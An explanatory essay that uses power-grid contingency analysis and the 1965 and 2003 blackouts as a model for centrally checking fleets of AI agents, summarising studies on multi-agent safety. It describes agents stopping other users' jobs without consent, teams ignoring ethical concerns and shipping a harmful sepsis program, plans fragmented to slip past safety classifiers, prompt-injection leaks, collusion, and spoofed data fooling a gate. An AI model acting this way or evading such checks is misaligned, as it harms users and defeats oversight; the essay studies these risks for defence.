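# Grid contingency analysis as a model for overseeing many specialized AI agents

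## How a power grid's central checker works, and what it would mean for AI agents

Grid contingency analysis checks in advance whether an electric power system would survive the failure of one of its parts. Control centers run it around the clock. A large grid connects thousands of generators with different owners, and each generator's output affects equipment the others depend on, so an output that is acceptable on its own can overload a line when combined with its neighbors' output. Companies that have many specialized AI agents working on the same computer systems face a similar problem. Grid operators use a central checker, a system that decides whether the combined actions of many participants may go ahead, and this is one possible model for overseeing such agents.

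### Generators, lines and ratings

Generators produce power, and the power customers draw from the grid is the load. A bus is a junction, usually inside a substation, where generators, loads and lines meet. Lines carry power from bus to bus. Because grids store little electricity, generation has to match load from moment to moment. All the connected machines share one alternating-current frequency, which drifts when generation and load don't match. A large enough drift forces generators to shut down.

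Every line has a rating, which is the most power it may carry. Heat usually sets this limit, because a heavily loaded line warms, stretches and sags toward the trees below it. Engineers give each line a normal rating for continuous use and a higher emergency rating for brief use after a failure elsewhere. The difference between the two gives the operator time to adjust the grid.

Power spreads over every path between generator and load, with more of it on the paths that offer less electrical opposition, so the seller can't choose its route. For example, a grid might have three buses joined in a triangle by identical lines, with a power plant at A, another at B and a city at C. If plant A sends 90 megawatts to the city, 60 go straight down line A–C and 30 go through B. If plant B sends 90 megawatts, 30 of them pass through A and down line A–C. If that line has a normal rating of 80 megawatts,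 it can carry either plant's share alone, but not the 90 megawatts that both plants together put on it. Whether plant A may run at 90 megawatts therefore depends on plant B's output, and neither owner can determine the answer from its own meters.

Utilities accept this interdependence because it saves money. In a 1993 history of power transmission, Casazza cited estimates that ties between US regions, together with the procedures for coordinating them, saved about $20 billion in 1989, mostly because utilities that share reserves need fewer power plants. Casazza also listed drawbacks, including that a disaster may affect a larger area. Balu, Bertram and colleagues wrote in *On-Line Power System Security Analysis* (1992) that small separate systems would each be at greater risk, but widespread blackouts would be impossible.

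### The system operator and its instructions

The system operator is the organization that balances a grid and keeps it within its limits. In much of the United States this is an independent body that owns no power plants, such as PJM Interconnection in the mid-Atlantic region. Elsewhere a utility or a national transmission company does the job.

In a wholesale market, the owner of each generator submits an offer stating how much power the unit can supply, at what price, and physical facts such as how fast it can change its output. The operator forecasts the load for the next few minutes, calculates the cheapest set of output levels that keeps the grid within its limits (security-constrained economic dispatch), and sends each generator its level. US market operators typically repeat this every five minutes, and automatic signals correct small imbalances in between. Utilities used this method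 before the markets existed. Casazza described utilities whose central computer held the fuel cost and efficiency of every unit, calculated the cheapest combination and signaled the units directly.

When the cheapest plan would overload part of the grid, the operator changes how much power each plant produces, which is called redispatch. Loehr (2008), a former head of the regional reliability council for the Northeast, told a US Senate committee that many systems routinely work around a bottleneck by running slightly more expensive plants near customers instead of cheaper remote ones. If redispatch is not enough, the operator can lower the voltage and, as a last resort, disconnect customers, which engineers call load shedding.

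Each checker is central only within its own territory. Hundreds of organizations each run a portion of the interconnected US grids, and according to *Transdisciplinary electric power grid science* (2013), none of them knows the state of an entire grid.

### N-1 and the 1965 blackout

A contingency is a possible failure that the operator tests in advance, such as the sudden loss of a line, a transformer or a generator. The N-1 rule requires the system to stay within its limits after losing any one component, so a grid of N components must be able to run on N minus 1. Most of the world's power systems operate this way, according to *Lecture Notes on Optimal Power Flow (OPF)* (2018).

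If both plants in the triangle cut back to 70 megawatts, each line into the city carries 70, safely under its normal rating of 80. But if line A–C then fails, the one remaining line into the city has to carry all 140 megawatts, far above an emergency rating of, say, 100. The grid therefore fails the test even though nothing is wrong with it at present.

Engineers worried about single failures long before the rule had its current status. Balu and colleagues wrote that for the first two thirds of the twentieth century, operators mainly ensured that enough spare generation was running to cover the loss of a generator, and checked the effects of taking out a line for maintenance. Planners provided the rest of the protection by building grids robust enough to withstand any "credible" disturbance.

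On November 9, 1965, that protection failed, and some 30 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario lost power. In a report to President Johnson four weeks later, the Federal Power Commission (1965) traced the cause to a relay, a device that measures the flow on a line and triggers a circuit breaker to disconnect it. The relay was on one of five lines that carried power north from the Sir Adam Beck plant at Niagara Falls toward Toronto. In 1963 Ontario Hydro, the province's utility, had set it to trip at about 375 megawatts, well below the line's capacity but well above the flows at the time. By the evening of the blackout, the average flow had climbed to 356 megawatts. At 5:16:11 p.m., an ordinary fluctuation raised the flow to the relay's setting, and the relay disconnected the line.

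Its power shifted to the other four lines and pushed each of them past its relay setting. All four tripped within about two and a half seconds. Roughly 1,500 megawatts that had been serving the Toronto area then reversed direction and surged into New York State, on top of about 1,800 megawatts already flowing south and east from Niagara. The state's main transmission system broke apart about a second later. Most of southern New York and lower New England had lost power within about 12 minutes.

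No equipment had broken, which is partly why investigators needed six days to find the origin. The people running Ontario's system did not know that the relay would operate at 375 megawatts. An N-1 test of that first line would have exposed the danger, but only if the testers had the true relay setting to compare with the predicted flow. Engineers at a plant on the St. Lawrence River had planned for losing the lines to Canada by arranging for five of its 16 generators to trip automatically, and that plant kept its local customers supplied. The Commission found that the simultaneous loss of all five northbound lines at Niagara was "unanticipated". In 1965, engineers planned for contingencies plant by plant, and the Commission complained that the region's companies had connected their wires without planning and operating them as one system.

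Before the blackout, utilities followed common criteria voluntarily, according to Hydro-Québec's *Reliability News No. 2*. In January 1966 the region's utilities signed the agreement that created the Northeast Power Coordinating Council (NPCC), and in September 1967 its members adopted written criteria for design and operation. Also in 1967, the Federal Power Commission issued a three-volume report with 34 recommendations, which Friedlander (1968), in *Prevention of power failures*, expected the industry to receive with mixed feelings. A national council, now the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), followed in 1968. Engineers already planned for the loss of a single component, and the blackout helped turn that practice into a regional rule that operators check as conditions change. The rules became mandatory only after another major blackout in August 2003. By 2008, Loehr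 testified, an operator who ran the grid so that a first contingency would cause overloads or a cascade risked fines of up to $1 million a day.

The 2004 revision of NPCC's *Basic Criteria for Design and Operation Of Interconnected Power Systems* applies the rule by requiring lines to be within their normal limits before any failure and within their emergency limits after the worst failure on a set list. The operator then has at most 30 minutes to readjust the system for the next failure. The "one" in N-1 refers more to events than to parts, since the list includes simultaneous faults on two circuits that hang from the same towers, and a fault combined with a breaker that fails to open. *Whither probabilistic security management for real-time operation of power systems* (2016) notes that control areas interpret the criterion slightly differently.

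Engineers have long known that the result depends on which disturbances are on that list. Balu and colleagues wrote that calling a grid "secure" because it survives a preselected set of disturbances is sometimes misleading, and that the label depends on an arbitrary classification. A grid can pass every test on the list and still be vulnerable to an event that isn't on it. A later directory, NPCC (2015), partly addresses this by requiring a company that becomes aware of an unlisted contingency with serious effects beyond its local area to plan or operate for that one too. Testing for several simultaneous losses would be more thorough, but *A Robust Optimization Framework for Energy System Capacity Expansion under Line Outage* (2026) notes that this scales poorly and attributes the wide use of N-1 to its computational simplicity.

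### The checker's cycle

A grid's checker works in a loop. Instruments across the grid measure flows, voltages and switch positions, and send the readings to the control center. Software there discards readings that make no sense and uses the rest to compute the most likely present state (state estimation). The operator predicts the load for the coming minutes and calculates a dispatch to meet it. The software then simulates the listed contingencies one after another and reports any that would push a line or a voltage past its limit. If one would, the operator either changes the plan before anything fails (preventive action) or makes sure that a prepared response would be fast enough after the failure (corrective action). Then the loop begins again. Balu and colleagues stressed that whether the system is normal and whether it is secure are separate questions, and that the second arises only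 when the system is normal.

### A fleet of AI agents

A company might run several specialized AI agents. A coding agent changes and releases software, a purchasing agent orders supplies and rents computing capacity, a scheduling agent decides which jobs run when, and a network agent changes routes and firewall rules. The agents share databases, budgets, login credentials and network links, much as generators share power lines.

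One night the coding agent proposes a release that will double the traffic to a customer database for an hour. The scheduling agent moves the monthly accounts into the same quiet hour. The network agent plans to take one of the two links to that database out of service for maintenance. A reviewer could reasonably approve each proposal on its own. Together they put far more traffic than usual onto a single link, and if that link fails, customers lose the service. The reviewer has missed joint safety, the property that actions are safe when taken together, not only one at a time.

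A central checker for the fleet would gather the agents' proposals, work out their combined effect and decide which may proceed. The part that releases or blocks a single action is a gate. One such design, the "gatekeeper" in a research program of ARIA, a British government research funder, would first test an action against a model. The table gives a hypothesis about how the grid's main concepts might carry over to AI agents. Its middle column describes established practice, and its right-hand column is inference. No published work appears to set out or test the whole comparison.

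| Concept | On a power grid | Proposed counterpart for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| State | Voltages, flows and switch positions at a given moment | Load on shared systems, money committed, permissions in force, and actions already under way |
| Limit | Normal and emergency ratings of lines; voltage limits | Capacity, spending and access limits, with a higher ceiling for short emergencies where one makes sense |
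| Offer | A quantity of power at a price, with the unit's physical constraints | A proposed action, with its expected effects, resource needs, deadline and value |
| Contingency | Sudden loss of a line, generator or transformer | Loss of an agent, tool, server or data source, or an agent that acts wrongly |
| Redispatch | New output levels that bring the grid back within its limits | Delaying, shrinking, reordering or reassigning the agents' actions |

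*Transdisciplinary electric power grid science* compares cascading blackouts to bank defaults and to computer viruses that spread between networks, and treats controlling such linked systems as a problem common to many fields. This supports the idea that other systems share the grid's problem, but it isn't evidence that the grid's solution works for them.

The first two rows look the most secure, at least for quantities that companies already meter, such as server load and spending. A rule against disclosing confidential data has no obvious unit of measurement comparable to the megawatt. The offer row is less secure. A grid operator who knows each generator's output and the layout of the lines can calculate the flows from physical laws, without relying on anyone's description of the consequences. No comparable equation gives the effects of a software release, and an agent's own forecast of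 them may be wrong.

Agents also fail differently from generators. A generator that fails usually stops, and its breaker disconnects it from the grid. An agent that goes wrong may keep working with valid credentials, so a contingency test would have to cover more than the loss of a component. Redispatch works on a grid because one plant's power can replace another's, but a purchasing agent generally cannot finish a coding agent's release. With a fleet of specialized agents, the checker would therefore usually have to delay work rather than reassign it.

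## Why approving each agent's action separately is not enough

A reviewer who checks agents' proposals one at a time can miss dangers that arise when the proposals are combined, for at least three reasons. Several agents may draw on the same limited resource, as the three proposals for the customer database did. Agents may have abilities that are harmful only when combined, such as reading private records and posting to a public website. An agent may also behave differently in a group, for instance by leaving a problem for another agent to handle. A grid-style check suits some of these problems much better than others.

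### Shared limits

Power grids have shared limits, as with the two plants in the triangle, and the same arithmetic applies to agents that share a budget or a server. A checker that has the limit and every agent's planned use can add up the planned uses and see whether the total is within the limit.

In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested what happens when nobody does this for the group. They built 77 scenarios in four simulated settings where users competed for something scarce: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, and a queue of software changes awaiting release. In one arrangement, a single coordinator agent served every user. In the others, each user had a separate agent that either could or could not message the others.

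Some of the largest gaps appeared in the computing budget test. Between 4 and 16 researchers each requested a batch of jobs, and together the requests exceeded the overnight budget. The score was the value of the finished jobs as a share of the best possible result. With Claude Opus 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, the coordinator scored 64 percent, separate agents that could exchange messages scored 30 percent, and separate agents that could not scored 7 percent. In larger teams, many agents did nothing. Among agents running on Claude Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66 percent in teams of four to 10 percent in teams of sixteen. Some other models instead repeatedly stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, so a run can score well even when it harms individual users.

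A central checker rules on work that others propose, so the remedies are more relevant to it than the coordinator is, since a coordinator does all the work itself. In the computing setting, Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent with no jobs of its own and told it to maximize the group's total value. This raised Claude teams' scores at every team size, whether the lead controlled the jobs or only gave advice.

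In the group-order setting, letting only a lead place the order barely helped. When the researchers reran failed Opus 5 cases this way, 47.4 percent succeeded, compared with 45.5 percent in a plain rerun. Success rose to 73.1 percent when software blocked the order until the agent placing it had read all its messages. The user's special request had gone to the ordering agent in at least 94 percent of runs, but the agent had seen it before ordering in only 47 to 67 percent, depending on the model. A central checker with the power to decide would have the same problem if it acted on incomplete information.

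The clinic results suggest that coordination doesn't always need a central coordinator. Giving every agent stricter booking instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' success rate from 70.5 percent to 95.3 percent, compared with 84.3 percent with a coordinator. The scores in all four settings mostly measure how well the group served its users, which is related to safety but not the same.

A grid-style check addresses shared limits directly, provided that agents declare their demands honestly and someone can measure the resource.

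### Combined capabilities

Adding up demands doesn't help when the danger comes from combining different capabilities. Spera (2026) formalized this problem in *Safety is Non-Compositional*. A capability is anything a system can do, such as searching a database or issuing a refund. A rule lists capabilities that must all be present and the new capabilities they make possible together. Mathematicians call such a rule a directed hyperedge, an arrow that can start from several points at once. The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything reachable by starting with A and applying the rules until nothing new appears. The designer forbids some capabilities, and A is safe if cl(A) contains none of them.

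The smallest case has three capabilities and one rule. Let u₁ be reading customer records, u₂ be posting to a public website, and f be publishing customer records, which is forbidden. The rule is that u₁ and u₂ together make f possible. One agent has only u₁ and another has only u₂:

- cl({u₁}) = {u₁}, so the first agent is safe.
- cl({u₂}) = {u₂}, so the second agent is safe.
- cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}, so the pair is unsafe.

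This example is enough to prove the theorem that combining two safe sets of capabilities can produce an unsafe one. It works because the rule requires more than one capability. If every rule needed only one, then one of the agents could already reach alone anything the pair could reach, and separate checks would be enough. Spera acknowledges that logicians and security engineers have long known the underlying mathematics, and presents the application to AI agents as new.

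The theorem rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that agents in a group pool their capabilities completely and that using a capability doesn't use it up. A grid is different in this second respect, because power from one plant leaves less room on a line for power from another. The theorem also assumes that the rules always work and that whoever runs the check knows all of them. It therefore shows that a pair of agents could reach a forbidden result, but not that they will.

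Under those assumptions, a central checker can easily pool the agents' capabilities, compute the closure and look for anything forbidden. This takes time roughly proportional to the size of the rulebook. Spera also proposes listing every minimal unsafe set in advance, meaning every unsafe combination that becomes safe if any one member is removed, and comparing each new group with the list. The paper describes deciding whether a given set belongs on the list as coNP-complete, which would make it very hard to compute. That appears to be a mistake, since the checker only has to compute the closure once for the whole set and once with each member left out. The main obstacle is the length of the list, which may be exponential.

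To find out how common "and" rules are, Spera examined 900 records of AI systems carrying out tasks with several software tools, taken from the public collections ToolBench and TaskBench. In 42.6 percent of the records, at least one step needed several capabilities at once (47.4 percent in ToolBench and 36.5 percent in TaskBench). A program inferred the dependencies in ToolBench, and two people who labeled a tenth of the sample agreed well with each other. Repeat studies on two more collections were pending when the paper appeared. The figure includes ordinary dependencies, such as a flight booking that needs both a price and a visa check, whether or not they are dangerous. It suggests that the "and" rules central to the theorem are common in practice, but it does not measure how often the result is harmful.

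A second proof, in Franco and Gershenson's *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026), shows that a company cannot make a list of certified agents on which two agents both appear exactly when they are safe together. The proof uses four very simple agents. Sender 1 sends the number 1 and stops, and sender 2 sends the number 2 and stops. Receiver 1 runs a dangerous program if it gets a 1, receiver 2 does so if it gets a 2, and otherwise they stop. Sender 1 and receiver 2 are safe together, so both must be on the list. Sender 2 and receiver 1 are also safe together, so they must be on it too. But then sender 1 and receiver 1 are both on the list, and they are unsafe together. A stricter list could guarantee safety by banning all receivers, but it would also reject many harmless pairs.

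Franco and Gershenson also considered a forbidden computation that two agents split between them. A monitor assigned to either agent sees only a permitted half. A monitor that reads everything both agents do can put the halves together, which is a good reason to have a central one. But its judgments may still be unreliable, because judging the whole is as hard as judging one complicated agent. They proved that even when each agent is simple enough to check completely on its own, checking the group can be PSPACE-complete, a class of problems for which computer scientists expect no fast general method. The agents may also belong to different companies, which may not let one monitor read everything.

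### A trial with 14 business requests

In *Semantic Intent Fragmentation*, a paper for a 2026 symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Ahad, Hossain and colleagues looked for such combinations in office work. They gave an AI planner 14 requests about finance, information security and personnel, and the planner split each one into three subtasks for other agents. Ten of the 14 plans broke policy. In one case, a company's board wanted live figures on customer accounts. Extracting the records, reformatting them and publishing them to an online dashboard are all routine steps, but in sequence they would have put personal data in an external workspace without the approval that company policy required.

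Ahad and colleagues write in their abstract that every subtask passed six families of safety classifiers, programs that flag harmful text. But in their detailed results, only two of the six acted as gates, and both passed all 42 subtasks. Two more raised no flags. Another flagged 16 of the 42, but it also flagged 7 of 24 subtasks from harmless plans, so its flags were barely informative. The last judged whole plans and flagged most of the harmful ones, but also every harmless one.

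A further result weakens the paper's claim that even a better classifier of single subtasks could not close the gap. When a language model reasoned through each plan, it found a violation within a single step in all 14 cases. The classifiers may therefore have missed some violations because the classifiers were weak, not because the violations were visible only in the whole plan.

The plan-level check had two parts, and both ran before any agent started work. A second language model read the whole plan, returned a verdict of safe, unsafe or uncertain, and had to cite the relevant policy clause. A program with fixed rules traced data through the plan and flagged data leaving the company, retrieval of more records than the task needed, deployment without human approval, and combinations of details that could identify a person. Together, the two parts caught all 10 violations and flagged none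 of eight harmless plans.

The perfect detection score is partly circular, because a plan counted as a confirmed violation only if the language model in the check had labeled it unsafe. Ten of the 14 plans were confirmed, and the model's result for the other four was uncertain. A separate scoring model rated all 14 as violations, but it also wrongly flagged about a third of the plans rewritten to comply. The fixed rules provide more independent evidence because they were not used to define a confirmed violation. They flagged 9 of the 10 confirmed violations and raised no false alarms.

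Eight harmless plans are too few to establish a low false-rejection rate, the share of safe actions that a gate blocks. A check that wrongly blocked 30 percent of harmless plans would have about a 6 percent chance of passing all eight. The 71 percent figure also does not apply to ordinary office requests, because the researchers had a language model write requests that sounded routine but would lead to violations. The study shows that a checker can examine a whole plan before release and sometimes catch what simple filters miss, but the checker's error rates in a real company are unknown.

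### Keeping capabilities apart

If the danger requires a combination, a designer can try to prevent that combination. The position paper *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia et al., 2026) proposes building AI systems out of agents with deliberately narrow information, authority and tools. Its clearest example is an agent that reads private mail, browses arbitrary web pages and sends messages. A hostile web page could instruct that agent to leak the mail. The paper suggests giving the three jobs to three agents with a verifier between them, so that a leak would have to cross an interface where the verifier could block it.

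Spera's theorem is compatible with this proposal as long as the interface really does restrict what passes between the agents. Spera's two agents are unsafe together even though each has only a single capability, but the proof assumes that they pool everything, which a controlled interface is meant to prevent. An agent that can post to a website cannot publish customer records it never receives.

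That condition is hard to meet. Agents that work together have to exchange something, and in Franco and Gershenson's construction a single number is enough to trigger the dangerous program. Hyland and colleagues warn that agents may hide forbidden information in a permitted channel, collude, or reassemble a dangerous set of capabilities by delegating work to one another. They concede that every component can satisfy its own safety contract while the system as a whole violates its contract. They call for "composition theorems", which would state when local guarantees carry over to the whole system, and say that without them, modularity is "an engineering heuristic rather than a safety guarantee". No such theorem seems to be ready yet for groups of AI agents. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, derive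 safety bounds from contracts between layers of protection around a single agent, and they list the extension to several agents as work still to be done.

Separation probably makes a central checker's work easier without replacing the checker. If most agents cannot reach sensitive data or outside channels, the checker has fewer points of access to watch. A grid-style check can then handle part of the problem, since it too calculates the combined result of many proposals and compares it with set limits. But people have to write down which capabilities combine into which harms, because physics doesn't supply those rules as it does for the grid. If they leave out a rule, the checker will miss the danger, much as the engineers of 1965 missed a relay setting they didn't know about.

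### Changed behavior in groups

The calculations so far assume that each participant's behavior is fixed. This can be a poor assumption for language models, because the same model may make different choices when it works in a team.

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared single agents with teams on ten consulting assignments and two software projects. Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 agents did better on business goals but worse on Anthropic's published ethical guidelines for its models. On a scale from 0 to 1, human raters who did not know which proposals came from teams gave the teams' consulting proposals an average of 0.38 for ethics and the single agents' proposals 0.72. In the transcripts, agents with narrow assignments tended to lose sight of the ethical constraints on the whole task. When agents raised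 concerns, other agents ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them.

With the newer Opus 4.5, the effect almost disappeared in the consulting assignments and in one of the two software projects, but it persisted in the other. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap in the two OpenAI models they tested.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, investigated the cause. It tested five Claude models on the two software projects, comparing one agent with a team of a manager and eight programmers. In one project, the agents had to write a program that decided which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They were told to catch at least 95 percent of cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the result showed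 which goal the agents had favored.

Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In the other project, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A company therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of the single model, or even from tests of the same team on another task. In a separate study, the sepsis gap had almost vanished with Opus 4.5, but it was large again with that model's successors, although the two studies organized their teams somewhat differently.

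Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap between single agents and teams to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem alone when others could deal with it. They had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Across the models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis project. Adjusting for those three behaviors reduced the difference to 4 points, which was no longer statistically significant, so the behaviors accounted for 84 percent of the gap. This is a correlation, because the researchers did not assign the behaviors at random. In the recommender project, the behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one model, Opus 4.7. There is less evidence from outside the laboratory, though the Cooperative AI Foundation's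 *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm of misbehaving agents in 2026 and mentions no sign that any agent tried to report or stop it.

The experiments with remedies are more convincing, and several versions tested separate approval directly by requiring a reviewer to approve each subtask before a programmer could finish it. This did not reliably close the gap, even when reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. A group chat was unreliable too. Appointing one programmer as safety lead, with the authority to change any file, raised the sepsis score by 26 points over an ordinary team's. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32 points. The same combination worked for most models on the recommender, but Opus 4.6 teams remained 8 points below a single agent. All the models came from one company, so the remedies may work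 differently elsewhere.

A grid-style calculation would probably have missed the sepsis failure. No agent exceeded a budget or misused a permission, and much of the harm came from omitted tests and repairs. A checker could require a test of the finished product before release, but someone would have to design that test for each product.

The closer parallel is the system operator as an institution, which has responsibility and authority for the whole grid, much as the safety lead had for the whole program. It is unclear whether a central checker would have the same good effect on AI agents, and it could even make them less careful. Shen and colleagues suspected that the mere presence of a reviewer discourages agents from examining their own work, because each assumes that safety is someone else's job.

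## Establishing the present state from independent evidence

A checker that predicts the effect of an action has to start from the system's present state. If it has that state wrong, it can approve something dangerous even when its calculation is flawless. Grid operators never see the whole state directly, so they use state estimation to infer it from thousands of readings, some of them late, missing or wrong. The method is good at catching a single faulty meter but much weaker against errors that affect several readings together. An AI agent and its gate have the same weakness if both rely on the same information.

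### How state estimation works

New readings typically reach the control center every few seconds to every few minutes. Software first uses the reported switch positions to work out which lines are connected. It then searches for the set of bus voltages that best fits the readings, because the voltages and the layout of the lines together determine every flow.

In the three-bus triangle, let x be the flow from plant A to the city and y the flow from plant B to the city. With three identical lines and no losses, the flow from A to B is x − y, and the city's load is x + y. Two unknowns therefore determine four quantities. If each of the four has a meter, there are two more readings than necessary. This surplus, called redundancy, makes it possible to find errors.

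Suppose plant A produces 120 megawatts and plant B produces 30. Line A–C then carries 90 megawatts, which is above its normal rating of 80, but its meter is faulty and reads 60. The other three meters are correct. Weighted least squares chooses the x and y that minimize

J = Σ [(zᵢ − hᵢ) / σᵢ]²

where zᵢ is a meter's reading, hᵢ is what the meter should read for a given x and y, and σᵢ is the meter's typical error. Dividing by σᵢ gives accurate meters more weight. If all four have a typical error of 2 megawatts, the weights are equal, and the solution is x = (60 + 30 + 150) / 3 = 80 and y = (60 − 30 + 150) / 3 = 60.

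| Meter | Reading (MW) | Estimate (MW) | Residual (MW) | Normalized residual (size) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line A–C | 60 | 80 | −20 | 12.2 |
| Line B–C | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Line A–B | 30 | 20 | 10 | 8.7 |
| City load | 150 | 140 | 10 | 8.7 |

The estimate for line A–C is already closer to the truth than the meter reading, but it puts the line exactly at its rating when the line is really 10 megawatts over. The residuals, the differences between readings and estimates, reveal the problem. Here J is 150, whereas with four readings, two unknowns and only ordinary meter errors, it would exceed 9.2 just 1 percent of the time. This chi-square test shows that something is wrong but not where.

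To find the faulty reading, the software divides each residual by its normal size, which differs from meter to meter. The A–C meter has the largest normalized residual, so the software discards its reading and solves again. The remaining three readings fit x = 90 and y = 60 exactly, and the new solution shows the overload.

The test depends on redundant meters. Without the city's meter, it would still detect a disagreement among the three line meters, but their normalized residuals would all be equal, so engineers could not tell which meter was wrong. With meters only on the two lines into the city, any pair of readings would be consistent, and the error would go unnoticed. Engineers use the term "critical measurement" for a reading that no other reading can check.

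These tests detect disagreement, so wrong readings that agree with each other can pass them. Errors in the software's map of the grid can also cause problems when the readings are right. If the map shows a disconnected line as connected, correct readings won't fit the equations, and the estimator may fail to produce a usable answer.

### The blackout of August 14, 2003

A wrong map of the grid helped cause the largest of the blackouts described so far. The blackout affected an area with about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, and some places had no power for four days. It began in northern Ohio on lines owned by the utility FirstEnergy. The Midwest ISO (MISO), a regional operator, was responsible for overseeing the grids of FirstEnergy and other utilities.

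According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the grid was still within its limits at 3:05 p.m. Investigators reconstructed its state at that moment with a model of more than 43,000 buses, which they matched to recordings from more than 1,500 locations. They then simulated more than 800 contingencies and found that the grid could have withstood any one of them, though the operators did not have this information at the time.

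MISO's estimator had been ineffective since about 12:15 p.m. Another utility's line was out of service, but the estimator's model still had it connected, so the solution fitted the readings badly. An analyst corrected the line's status and had a good solution by 1:00. While troubleshooting, he had switched off the trigger that ran the estimator every five minutes, and he forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

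Colleagues noticed at about 2:40 and restored the trigger, but the estimator failed again. At 2:02 a tree had knocked out the Stuart–Atlanta line in southern Ohio, and no automatic link passed that line's status to MISO's model. An engineer identified the line as the likely cause, but a MISO operator mistakenly said it was in service. A call to the neighboring operator PJM at about 3:29 finally confirmed that the line was out. The estimator and the contingency analysis that depended on it were not back in full automatic operation until 4:04.

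In a separate failure, FirstEnergy's alarm software, which draws operators' attention to important changes, froze shortly after 2:14 p.m. The main server running it failed at 2:41. A backup server took over the frozen program and failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server at 3:08 and believed they had fixed the problem, but did not check with the operators that alarms were working. Meanwhile, the rest of the system generally kept collecting accurate readings and sending them to neighbors. The operators could have found the changes by searching through their displays, but they did not know they needed to.

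At 3:05:41 the Harding–Chamberlin line touched an overgrown tree and disconnected while carrying only 44 percent of its rated power. The grid no longer met the N-1 rule, because losing one more line or the Perry nuclear plant would have pushed other lines above their emergency ratings. FirstEnergy had 30 minutes to correct this but did not know the line had disconnected. MISO received a signal that circuit breakers had opened, but its software did not connect the signal to the loss of a line.

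The second line, Hanna–Juniper, hit a tree at 3:32. The third, Star–South Canton, disconnected for good at 3:41 after several brief tree contacts. Their power moved to smaller lines, which overloaded and sagged, and sixteen of those eventually failed. At 4:05:57 the heavily overloaded Sammis–Star line disconnected when its relay responded to the high current and low voltage as if there were a short circuit. Within about seven minutes, more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. Engineers call this kind of chain, in which each failure causes the next, a cascade.

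A second investigation, NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), found that the danger could have been visible much earlier. MISO had another monitoring tool, but its information about disconnected lines came from a database that companies did not have to update in real time. With current data, the tool would have shown by 3:10 that losing Hanna–Juniper would overload another line. Hanna–Juniper failed 22 minutes later. NERC also noted that FirstEnergy had no way to detect a failed alarm system. Its operators received no new alarms for more than 90 minutes, when scores of routine ones would normally have arrived, and nobody concluded that the alarms were broken.

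Correct information reached the control room by telephone. The neighboring utility American Electric Power called at 2:32 about the first brief failure of the Star–South Canton line, and called again at 3:19. FirstEnergy's operator replied that there had been no alarm and therefore no problem. American Electric Power then began to treat its own recording as a "fluke". Staff at the Perry plant reported voltage spikes several times. These reports were independent of the broken software, but for over an hour the operators dismissed them because that software had raised no alarm.

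The Task Force concluded that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of load around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis–Star line failed would have averted the blackout. That is about a fifth of the area's peak load that year and less than 3 percent of the 61,800 megawatts eventually affected. It also cautioned that by 3:46, when the companies began to understand their situation, even a large cut may have come too late. FirstEnergy had no automatic load-shedding scheme and did not try to shed load manually. Operators with a correct picture of the grid at 3:10 might still have made a bad decision, but without that picture they had little reason to act.

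### A gate that shares the agent's evidence

In Ohio, people were misled because they relied on old information and software that gave no warning. An AI agent and the gate checking it can fail in a similar way when both rely on the same bad data. *Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) tested this on a simulated power grid.

The decisions concerned how much power each solar installation may send out. The operator caps this amount because too much solar power on a sunny day can push the local voltage above its limit. When an agent asks to raise some of the caps, a gate estimates the present voltages, runs the usual bad-data tests, and uses a model of the grid to predict the voltages after the change. TwinGridShield, an earlier gate for AI agents, also tests proposals in a grid model.

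Xia used a standard 123-bus test grid with 26 added solar installations. One simulation served as the real grid, hidden from the agent and the gate. A second, built from the operator's records, served as the gate's model. Xia tested 1,654 requests, all chosen to bring the voltage close to the limit of 5 percent above nominal. Without any corruption, the ordinary gate approved 3 percent of unsafe requests (its unsafe-approval rate) and rejected 3 percent of safe ones.

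Xia then simulated an attacker who controlled the data from the solar installations. The false readings were consistent enough with the other readings to pass the bad-data tests, and the ordinary gate approved 95 percent of the unsafe requests. Local grids have few meters, and the operator's forecasts of customer demand were often off by about 30 percent. That left little to check the solar data against, so the solar readings were nearly critical measurements, in the sense used for the triangle.

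Asking the same source again did not help, because the attacker could repeat the false values. Larger safety margins rejected many safe requests. Requiring the predicted voltage to stay half a percent below the limit rejected 51 percent of safe requests and still let through 71 percent of unsafe ones. A one percent margin lowered unsafe approvals to 22 percent but rejected every safe request in the test.

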